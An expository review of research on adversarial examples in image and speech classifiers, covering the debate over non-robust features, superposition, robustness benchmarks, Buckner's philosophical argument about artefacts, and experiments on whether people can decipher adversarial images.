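The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to these experiments in August 2019, with the researchers' answers. Buckner observes that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings. Some replies also narrowed what the findings mean.

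Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found another way a network could learn from the randomly labelled images. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random labelling, the feature at first has no connection with the labels. The attack then moves it slightly towards "cat" in every image labelled "cat" and slightly towards "dog" in the others, so a network can learn the ordinary, visible difference between cats and dogs from these small shifts. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They can't explain the result with shifted labels, because a cat labelled "dog" would still have a value of at least 0.9 on this feature, and the network would learn to associate cat-like values with the label "dog".

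Eric Wallace replied that the new network may simply be copying the original one. The perturbations depend on the original network, so the altered images contain information about how it classifies. Wallace showed that networks can learn in a similar way from another network's mistakes on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that a kind of copying takes place, but argue that it supports their case, because what the new network copies would not help it classify ordinary photographs unless the original network's features were useful there too.

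Nakkiran made the most important qualification by constructing adversarial examples that are only bugs. At each step, the method changes the image so that the target network moves towards the wrong category while ten other networks stay with the correct one. This removes whatever the networks would all respond to. The examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network chose the attacker's category only 0.8% of the time.

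When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels on these images, the new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted answer for 75.9%. A network trained on images from the standard attack, at the same limit of 8/255, classified 23.7% correctly and gave the shifted answer for 40.4%. This reproduced the original effect, but this time the network relied more on what people can see than on the perturbations. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues reported evidently depends on the kind of attack and the network.

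Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no faint patterns. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and still works when every pixel value changes by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A network trained until it fitted almost all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

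Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing, which strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features.

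This exchange weakens the simplest version of the deficit view, which holds that a network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is responding to nothing. Standard attacks often work by altering patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, though these patterns may not be real properties of animals and objects. Nakkiran's results also rule out the opposite generalisation, that a fooled network is always responding to useful patterns, because it may be responding to an accident of its training. One can't tell which has happened by looking at a single adversarial example.

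The definition of a non-robust feature is also less strict than the experiments' test. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), one example combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The combination meets the formal definition, although the part that an attacker can reverse predicts nothing. Nakkiran considers the definition empty for a similar reason, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Engstrom and colleagues answer that such combinations would have failed in the experiment with shifted labels, where only the useless part would have changed. The case for useful non-robust features therefore depends more on that experiment than on the definition.

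### Features that share directions inside a network

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Each layer describes an image as a list of numbers, one for each unit. Many researchers think that a layer represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of these numbers, so that more fur in the image moves the numbers further along the fur direction. A layer of 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap usually does little harm because only a few features are present in any one image.

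The overlap means that one feature can look like another. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and points in direction vᵢ, the amount of feature j that later layers read is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vᵢ·vⱼ) over all the other features.

Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the gibbon reading, as much as a gibbon feature at full strength would. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, except that the small contributions come from the network's internal features.

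In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small models that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were, since a model can pack rare features more tightly. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

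Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ImageNet networks. These are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. They worked better on robust networks, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last layer examined from about 126 to 351.

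The result for robust networks fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues equally well. A network that has learned not to use non-robust features has fewer features to represent, so it would need less superposition even if superposition does not make networks fragile.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, obtained stronger evidence from an artificial task. Each input value counted as evidence for one category, and the correct answer was the category with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after any perturbation. They forced the network to represent the categories in fewer dimensions than there were categories, which made the representations overlap. They used the overlaps to predict the best attack, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction, with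 a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. When the network had one dimension for each category, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same task may also explain why attacks transfer. When the inputs varied independently, separately trained networks arranged their categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers correlated the inputs so that evidence for neighbouring categories tended to occur together, the networks arranged their categories in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Shared data can therefore cause transfer even when the data do not force any network to be fragile, so transfer alone does not prove that networks have learned the same non-robust features. The experiment with shifted labels remains the better evidence for such features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition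 could explain that result too, if the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

The account works less well for more typical image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and limited the networks' final representation of each image to a few numbers. They then predicted how an attack that pushed an image from one category towards another would change the scores of the other eight. With two numbers, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, even though the calculation included only successful attacks. Something other than overlap between the categories must explain most of the pattern in the attacks on the ten-number network.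 Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

### The price of robustness and the current record

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences. Communications of the ACM describes one of these, which rebuilt each image without its fine noise before classifying it. It was hard to fool until another team warped the images with larger-scale changes.

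The main drawback of adversarial training, apart from the extra computation, is lower accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 95.25% to 90.83% in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this loss, because the training forces a network to ignore information that helps it classify photographs. Ilyas told the magazine that the loss is "not necessarily a bad thing", since the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network does if we want it to recognise things as people do. The account also implies that robust networks need more training images, because they can use less of the information in each one.

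RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a fixed set of strong attacks and accepts better attacks from outside researchers. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, its top entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. This network, from 2024, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its ordinary accuracy is close to that of a standard network, but an attacker can still make it fail on about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, where the top entry has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

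These scores are upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones fail. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% in the standard test, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The scores also cover only one kind of change. According to Communications of the ACM, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team found that adversarially trained networks seem more prone than others to give the same answer to completely different images. High robust accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network categorizes images as people do.

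### What network experiments leave open about people

None of these experiments tested people. Ilyas and colleagues call a label wrong when it differs from the original photograph's label. Researchers usually make this comparison instead of asking people.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. A faint pattern can be as useful as an ear to a network trained only for accuracy. Buckner suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because their minds can't take in fine detail spread across a whole picture. Another possibility is that the visual system registers some of the patterns but gives them too little weight to change the answer. A network's accuracy would be the same in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

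## Whether features that only machines detect are real or artefacts

The experiment with shifted labels showed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help a network classify them. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, argues that these patterns might be properties of animals and objects that people do not see, or by-products of the equipment, like lens flare. Either kind could help a network predict the right answer, so we can't tell from its accuracy which kind it relies on. Buckner made this argument in a 2020 preprint and revised it later that year for *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

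### Green, grue and the limits of a good test score

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added the "new riddle of induction", which is reviewed in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025). Suppose that every emerald examined so far was green. "Grue" means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. If the date is 1 January 2030, as in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), every emerald examined so far has also been grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds in 2031. Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if we may extend it from past cases to new ones, and he asked what makes "green" projectible and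 "grue" not.

The date in the definition of "grue" does not make it more complicated than "green", because which word needs a date depends on which colour words are basic. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before 2030 and green afterwards, would have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying and justifying, which may be an accident of history.

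A network's test score also doesn't show which features the network relies on. A floppy ear and a faint pixel pattern may both go with the label "dog" throughout a standard benchmark. Finding out which one the network uses requires a new kind of picture, in which the two don't appear together.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on medical images. On ordinary test scans of the retina, the standard network had an accuracy of 82.90% and the adversarially trained one 72.60%, so the non-robust features seemed worth using. When the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the scans, the standard network's accuracy fell to 27.72% and the other's to 60.90%. The same pattern appeared on tissue slides, but not on chest X-rays for pneumonia.

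The standard network's performance on clean scans didn't indicate that it would fail in this way. But its failure doesn't prove that the patterns were artefacts, because blurring can also erase real fine texture in the tissue.

### Quine's answer

The philosopher W. V. Quine replied to Goodman in 1969 that evolution shaped our preference for certain properties. Green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Evolution therefore gives us some reason to trust the similarities we find natural.

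This reason has limits. Ancestors who tracked grue would have done just as well as those who tracked green, since both groups lived before 2030. Buckner leaves open whether Quine solved the riddle, but argues that even if evolution gives us grounds to trust the properties we notice, it doesn't justify rejecting the ones we miss. Quine thought that a mature science would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal" and keep whatever classifications worked best. Zoologists did this when they grouped whales with mammals despite their resemblance to fish.

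Non-robust features lie outside our natural sense of similarity almost by definition, because an attacker can reverse them without changing what people see. Buckner suggests that networks could give science a different starting point, less restricted by human evolution. If such features helped scientists predict and control more, Quine's own reasoning would support using them. But perhaps nobody would ever feel they understood the resulting explanations.

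### Lens flares, overshoots and plumage

Researchers had mostly debated whether non-robust features are signal or noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, artefacts, which he defines as systematic, reproducible patterns produced by an interaction between our instruments and the world. Unlike noise, an artefact can be a reliable clue. A lens flare shows roughly where a light source is and how bright it is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape, which depends largely on the lens. We know how flares arise, so we don't mistake them for objects in the scene.

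His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the series is

(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …).

The sum of five waves overshoots to about 1.18 just after the signal jumps up to 1. The sum of 125 waves follows the signal much more closely almost everywhere but still overshoots to about 1.18, with the peak a five-hundredth of a cycle from the jump instead of a twentieth. The overshoot shows very accurately where the jump is, but its height is about 18% above the signal's.

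Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Buckner notes that the overshoot in a heartbeat recording could help a doctor pick out the phases of each beat, but could cause a serious error if the doctor used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage.

On the other side, Buckner describes animals with four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, where most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may look strikingly patterned to another bird. The pattern is a real property of the feathers, and it may explain why a mating display works. A non-robust feature could be real, like the plumage pattern, or an artefact, like the overshoot, and people's inability to see it is consistent with either.

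The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that ordinary photographs contain the useful patterns, but not whether those patterns belong to the objects pictured. Photographs also contain artefacts, such as lens flares. A faint pattern that goes with cats might come from their fur, or from the cameras, lighting and image processing typical of cat pictures. Ilyas and colleagues say that networks detect the "inherent geometry of the data", which could mean either.

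### Protein folding

Buckner's main case is protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes a particular shape. Scientists had long predicted these shapes with models of the energy of different arrangements. People could understand these models, but the models' accuracy seemed to have a limit. The first version of AlphaFold, a network from Google's DeepMind, then improved accuracy by 15% when it first entered the field's regular prediction contest.

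Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that networks succeed at this task by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole chain that predict the shape but no person can grasp. These would resemble non-robust features in images. He calls the comparison speculative, and the work he cites for it used a different network to study the surfaces of proteins and how they interact. He argues that whether biologists should rely on such fingerprints depends on whether they are artefacts and, if they are, on whether anyone understands how they arise.

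The second version of AlphaFold complicates the example. Boge (2024) reports in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for two thirds of the test proteins. Its designers had supplied information about the evolutionary history of proteins, physical forces and geometry, so its success came partly from facts that biologists already understood, although how it combined them remained obscure.

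### What would count as evidence

Buckner calls for a theory of how artefacts arise in deep networks, to help tell them from real features. It would begin by classifying non-robust features. Some combine many clues that are almost useless alone into a useful one, and he thinks scientists might keep these, as we keep our notion of a texture. Others mix a reliable feature with a useless, fragile one, as in Goh's example. Scientists could drop such a mixture, which is as contrived as "grue", because the reliable part predicts at least as well alone.

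Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, sorted adversarial images by testing each one on four other networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights. If the altered image also changed those networks' answers substantially, they took it to exploit features of the data. Otherwise, they called it an "adversarial bug". When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, those from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made to fool only the target. This method separates predictive patterns from accidents of training, but it can't distinguish a predictive artefact from a real property.

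The theory should also identify which design choices produce which features in a network. Buckner's example is the faint checkerboard patterns that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. Researchers traced them to the size of the steps in which the network assembled an image, and assembling the image differently largely removed them. Superposition, in which a network stores too many features in too little space, might similarly explain adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can activate a network's features in combinations that natural images never produce. The resulting answer would then be an artefact of how the network stores features, although this would not explain why some non-robust features are useful in ordinary photographs.

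Buckner borrows another test, triangulation, from sociology. Sociologists have no perfect method, so they trust a finding more when several very different methods agree on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, and the other three had the network match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier could identify objects from what each network had learned.

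On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust features gave 88.0% of the accuracy of unmodified images when training used labels, and 86.1% when the task was to remove noise. Non-robust features gave 64.5% and 14.1%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and are not "real" features.

This is the best evidence so far for the view that these features are artefacts, but it has weaknesses. Li and colleagues extracted the features with networks trained on labels, which gave that method an advantage. The result of triangulation also depends on which methods are compared. In the earlier experiments, five network designs all learned from the same non-robust features, so these features pass the test when only the design varies but fail when the training task varies. Agreement can also be too strict a test of whether a feature is real,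 since observers with ordinary human eyesight would all agree that the bird's plumage is dull.

The preprint proposes another test, omitted from the journal version, which checks whether changing the feature changes anything else. Buckner used to cycle regularly through a German forest where flickering sunlight set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spread across his vision. The aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but medicine that stopped it would not have changed the forest, so the aura was not a property of the forest. If biologists could produce a chosen fold by changing an interaction fingerprint, they would have strong evidence that the fingerprint was real. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to rely on weaker evidence because they cannot intervene on what they study.

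For photographs, this test would require changing the cat or the camera and checking whether the faint pattern changed too. The experiments in the previous section changed only the images, so they cannot show whether the pattern belongs to cats.

### Replies from philosophers of science

Boge agrees with Buckner about science but not about adversarial examples. He argues that networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function as concepts within some range of tasks and fail outside it. A network with a proxy for "panda" can sort photographs without connecting pandas to anything else a person knows about them. Boge thinks it is a stretch to say that a network fooled by a tiny change has an alien concept. He argues that if a police officer let a wanted criminal pass because of a little make-up, nobody would say the officer had an alien concept of a face.

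The comparison assumes that the change is small, which is true by human standards. But if the network relies on exactly the patterns that the attacker reversed, the change is large in the features that determine its answer. Boge's better argument is that networks fail in varied ways. He cites studies in which networks failed after a few pixels were added at random or the scale of the pixel values shifted slightly, and in which heavier simulated snow did not always cause more errors than light snow. A hidden but useful property does not obviously explain all of these failures. Freiesleben (2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, though not by storing each in a single unit.

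Boge worries that a network used in science might be an "Actually Smart Hans", which predicts well from real features for which scientists have no concept. The name reverses the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unintended cues. Boge illustrates the difficulty with SciNet, a network that learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. One of its three central units tracked the damping of the swing, another tracked the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing. The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists already had names for them. If a unit had tracked an unknown property, they would not have known what to compare it with.

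Even a real feature might therefore add little to anyone's understanding. Buckner anticipates this objection and replies that explanations have other virtues, such as precision, accuracy and fit with established theory, which scientists can weigh against the loss of intelligibility. *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, however, argues that networks rarely meet the conditions for giving people explanatory understanding, whichever of several accounts of explanation is used.

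In a later paper, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) accuses critics of networks of "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. He argues that a network's answers to adversarial examples may even be correct. If the features are predictive, he says, a network should no more be faulted for detecting them than Einstein should be for seeing what others had missed in the equations of gravity.

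Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places deep learning in the old dispute between empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, and nativists, who stress what is innate. According to the *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner thinks that psychologists have underrated animals by overestimating how well people do on the same tasks, and that sceptics who dismiss networks for their supposed mistakes show the same bias.

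### Whose standard makes an answer wrong

The suggestion that the network may be right is strongest where a measurement can show that people are wrong. Laboratories can determine a protein's shape, so when a network's prediction differs from the experts', the experts may turn out to be wrong. Measurements could also test Einstein's predictions.

Buckner says in the preprint that there is usually no such fact about adversarial images. He compares them with the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. People could settle the colour of that dress by looking at it in good light, but an artificially generated picture of a dress doesn't show a real dress that they could check.

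This is true of many fooling images but not of the panda. A panda was in front of the camera, and an invisible change to the file does not alter that. The answer "gibbon" is false whatever people see in the image, since a zoologist could confirm the animal's species from a blood sample.

The answer would still be wrong even if the network had responded to a real property of gibbons. Smoke is a real sign of fire, and someone who sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine may sensibly call the fire brigade, but there is still no fire. The attacker likewise adds a sign of a gibbon to a picture without one. Buckner's argument can therefore justify the network's use of the feature, but not its answer about this picture.

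Non-robust features can also mislead without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds unaltered test photographs that robust networks classify better than standard ones do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong category. These are still errors about ordinary photographs, but they do not show that the features are artefacts, because any imperfect clue, even a floppy ear, sometimes misleads.

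The correct reading of a stop sign is the human one, because traffic law gives the sign its meaning and the sign works only if drivers can read it. A network that classifies a stickered stop sign as a different sign is wrong, even if the stickers contain a pattern that really is more common on the other sign.

Fooling images are the hardest to judge. AlexNet's label "starfish" is false as a description of what the picture shows, because no starfish was photographed to make it. But AlexNet can only output labels from a fixed list, and "starfish" might be the category on that list that the picture most resembles. To test this, it makes sense to ask people to choose from the same list.

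## Experiments in which people guess the machine's answer

Nguyen and colleagues had described fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on anyone. Zhou and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that some of the images make sense once you know the network's label. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), they recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, all from attacks designed to fool machines without regard to human vision. They gave people a shortened version of AlexNet's list of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

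### The guessing task

Participants read that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures, and that their job was to guess those answers. In the first experiment, they saw 48 patterned fooling images one at a time, each with two labels. One was AlexNet's label for that image, and the other was picked at random from its labels for the other 47. People chose the correct label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 45 of the 48 images, more people chose AlexNet's label than the random one.

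People might do well on this test just by matching colours. AlexNet called one round golden blob a "bagel", and the blob obviously looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative label, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the images, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

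Next, they showed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer as before. AlexNet's label was among that group's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. Another group picked a label to answer "What is this?" and agreed with AlexNet about as often. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on asking people to imagine how a machine thinks.

The fooling images that look like television static were a harder test. Participants saw eight of them alongside a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that matched best. For six of the eight images, the most popular choice agreed with the network's.

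Three experiments used perturbed images, in which people could still see the original object:

- An attack had altered 100 handwritten digits, changing up to 14% of the pixels, so that a network misread them. Participants had to say which digit the machine had seen, and they could not choose the original one.
- In 22 photographs, a small patch of noise in one corner made a network see, for example, a jaguar instead of a daisy. The inventors of this attack had noticed that the patches sometimes look like tiny pictures of the wrong category.
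- The last set had 106 computer-generated objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a network label it a power drill from several angles.

People guessed the network's answer more often than chance in all three.

The experiments did not include changes as small as the one made to the panda picture. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in that picture, but they attributed this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to how people classify objects. Their results therefore apply only to attacks that people can see.

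### Looking like a thing and looking to be it

Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without looking to be a dog, so nobody who points out the resemblance is making a mistake. A classifier can't express this distinction because it can only give the label that fits best. On this reading, "bagel" may mean only that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. Zhou and Firestone don't claim that participants recognised bagels and robins in the ordinary sense. Few people could have named the categories without seeing the labels.

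If so, the network has learned something about how bagels look but cannot distinguish looking like a bagel from being one. This would weaken the deficit view's argument from fooling images, which treats the label as a mistaken belief about what is in the picture. But the missing answer cannot be the whole problem, because new fooling images still got through after Nguyen and colleagues added a category for them.

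### How "above chance" can hide disagreement

Three psychologists at the University of Bristol first replied in a conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019). In a longer reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), they accepted that people agreed with the networks more often than chance, but argued that the agreement was weak.

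For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants scored above chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who picks at random will match AlexNet on one image on average, so two matches count as above chance. If every participant matched AlexNet on exactly two images, 100% of them would be above chance, but their average agreement with AlexNet would be only 4%.

The same thing happens with two labels. If everyone had a 60% chance of agreeing with the network on each image, about 90% of people would agree with it on more than half of the 48 images. The second experiment had similar results, with 91% of participants above chance and an average agreement of 62%.

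The table combines the percentages that Zhou and Firestone reported with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
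| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits to choose from | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects, two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

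When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with AlexNet about five times as often as expected by chance, but they still disagreed with it on about 43 of the 48 images. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments matched it on 24 or more.

A few images accounted for much of the agreement. When people answered "What is this?", a majority chose AlexNet's label for only one image, the "chainlink fence", which Dujmović and colleagues say simply shows a fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was not reliably above chance. On average, AlexNet's label was the tenth most popular choice.

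### Harder labels and different images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a visible clue, such as a colour or a curve, to rule out labels that obviously didn't fit. If so, people should agree with the machine less often when all the labels fit the clue. To test this, the researchers gave ten of the patterned images four labels each. For example, AlexNet had classified an image with a glowing orange curve as a volcano, so the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

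People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another group saw the same images with three random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The network had picked its label from 1,000 categories, including all the close rivals, with more than 99% confidence. From the orange curve, people could tell that the picture was more like a volcano than a penguin, but not that it was more like a volcano than a lighter.

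Part of the difference in confidence comes from the formula that turns a classifier's scores into confidences, which can make a modest lead look like near certainty. Zhou and Firestone point out that applying the formula to people's votes could also give high confidence. For example, if one label had 30 votes and its nearest rival had 25, the formula would give the first label about 99%. However, this matches the network's answer only when the network's label gets the most votes. When people chose from 48 labels, the network's label did not get the most votes for at least three quarters of the images.

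People's agreement with the network also depended on which image represented a category. Nguyen and colleagues' program had made five images for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category, such as a penguin, and then tested new participants on those images with random alternative labels. Agreement was well above chance for the images that looked most like the category and below chance for those that looked least like it. Some difference was inevitable because the images were chosen by appearance, but it is more telling that the network was equally confident about all five, regardless of how much they looked like the category to people.

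Agreement also depended on the kind of image. With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with networks trained on photographs 26% of the time, but for images made to fool a digit-reading network, agreement was close to the 10% expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static, using a gradient search from random noise like the one Salvatore and colleagues used. They stopped the search when a network was more than 99% confident. People who had to match one of three such images to a category did no better than chance overall, and did not do reliably better on any single image. Such a search can end after a very small change to the noise, so the images may have contained no visible clues.

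The last experiment tested Zhou and Firestone's prediction that if an attack is visible, works on many networks and fools a system as accurate as people, people will tend to see a resemblance between its images and the wrong category. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, leaving out any that simply showed the labelled object. People preferred that label to random alternatives, as the prediction implies, but chose it less often than chance when the alternatives were based on names that other people had suggested for the images. The label evidently reflected a resemblance that people could see, but not the one they found most striking.

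### What the two sides disagree about

Firestone was one of the reviewers of the reply by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal *eLife* published the exchange. In his review, he compares the original experiments to testing a claim that a diet is "totally" ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if nobody loses much. He says he and Zhou set out to refute only the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and quotes a message in which Nguyen agreed that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

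Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's group claimed only that such images can be made, which is still true. They also quote stronger statements from the 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". The figures support Firestone's modest conclusion, but they don't show universal agreement.

Firestone raises a fair objection to the harder labels. Dujmović and colleagues chose labels that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. This shows only that the network's label was not people's favourite, and he had never claimed it was. He also doubts that people read all 48 labels in the few seconds they took to answer. If they didn't, the 10% figure underestimates what they could see. The researchers reply that they concentrated on this test because it comes closest to the network's own task.

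Zhou and Firestone think the agreement between people and networks shows some meaningful similarity in the features they use. Dujmović and colleagues think educated guesses from superficial features would produce the same agreement even if the two systems worked in fundamentally different ways. They also reject the limits of human eyesight as the main explanation for the differences between people and networks. Networks fail when an object changes colour or is turned to an unusual angle, and people can see those changes clearly.

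The experiment with close rivals supports the Bristol group on this point. If people had perceived what made the network label the image a volcano, they should not have chosen "lighter" or "missile" instead so readily.

### Tests that underestimate listeners

In *Can you hear me now?*, a study of sound, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that some comparisons exaggerate the gap between people and machines because the test is too hard for people. Researchers can read a machine's answer directly, but people often perceive more than they can report. For example, some patients with damage to the brain's visual areas cannot say how a line is tilted, yet choose correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

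Their example is a kind of hidden voice command that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2016. It targeted Sphinx, a speech-recognition system that uses stored statistics about each speech sound instead of a neural network. The attack finds the measurements that best fit Sphinx's statistics for a phrase, then builds a sound clip with those measurements, keeping every speech sound as short as possible. Sphinx transcribes the clip correctly, but Carlini's group reported that 0% of listeners understood it.

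For the journal version, Lepori and Firestone (2022) repeated the transcription test with their own clips. Listeners who heard each clip once correctly transcribed 0.6% of the altered phrases, compared with 97% of the same phrases in ordinary computer speech. In the main experiments, listeners instead chose between two answers. Each experiment had 100 participants, and about three quarters of them passed the checks on attention and sound quality.

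| Task | Correct answers (50% by chance) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the last word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The missing-word tasks show that listeners understood some of the words, since the right answer to "It is no use crying over spilled" depends on what the phrase means. Seeing the word "milk" might have helped them hear the rest, so the fourth experiment hid the options at first. Listeners could still replay a clip after seeing the options. When they chose not to, their accuracy was 69.8%, though these may have been the clips they found easiest. Both tasks used only the 20 phrases, out of 54, that earlier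 listeners had most often identified correctly as speech.

Lepori and Firestone consider the sums the strongest evidence, because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong. Someone who heard only "minus" could guess that the smaller number was right, but when that guess would have been wrong, listeners were still right 67.8% of the time. They evidently understood some whole sums, though perhaps not many, since listeners who understood 29% of the sums and guessed the rest would also score about 64.6%.

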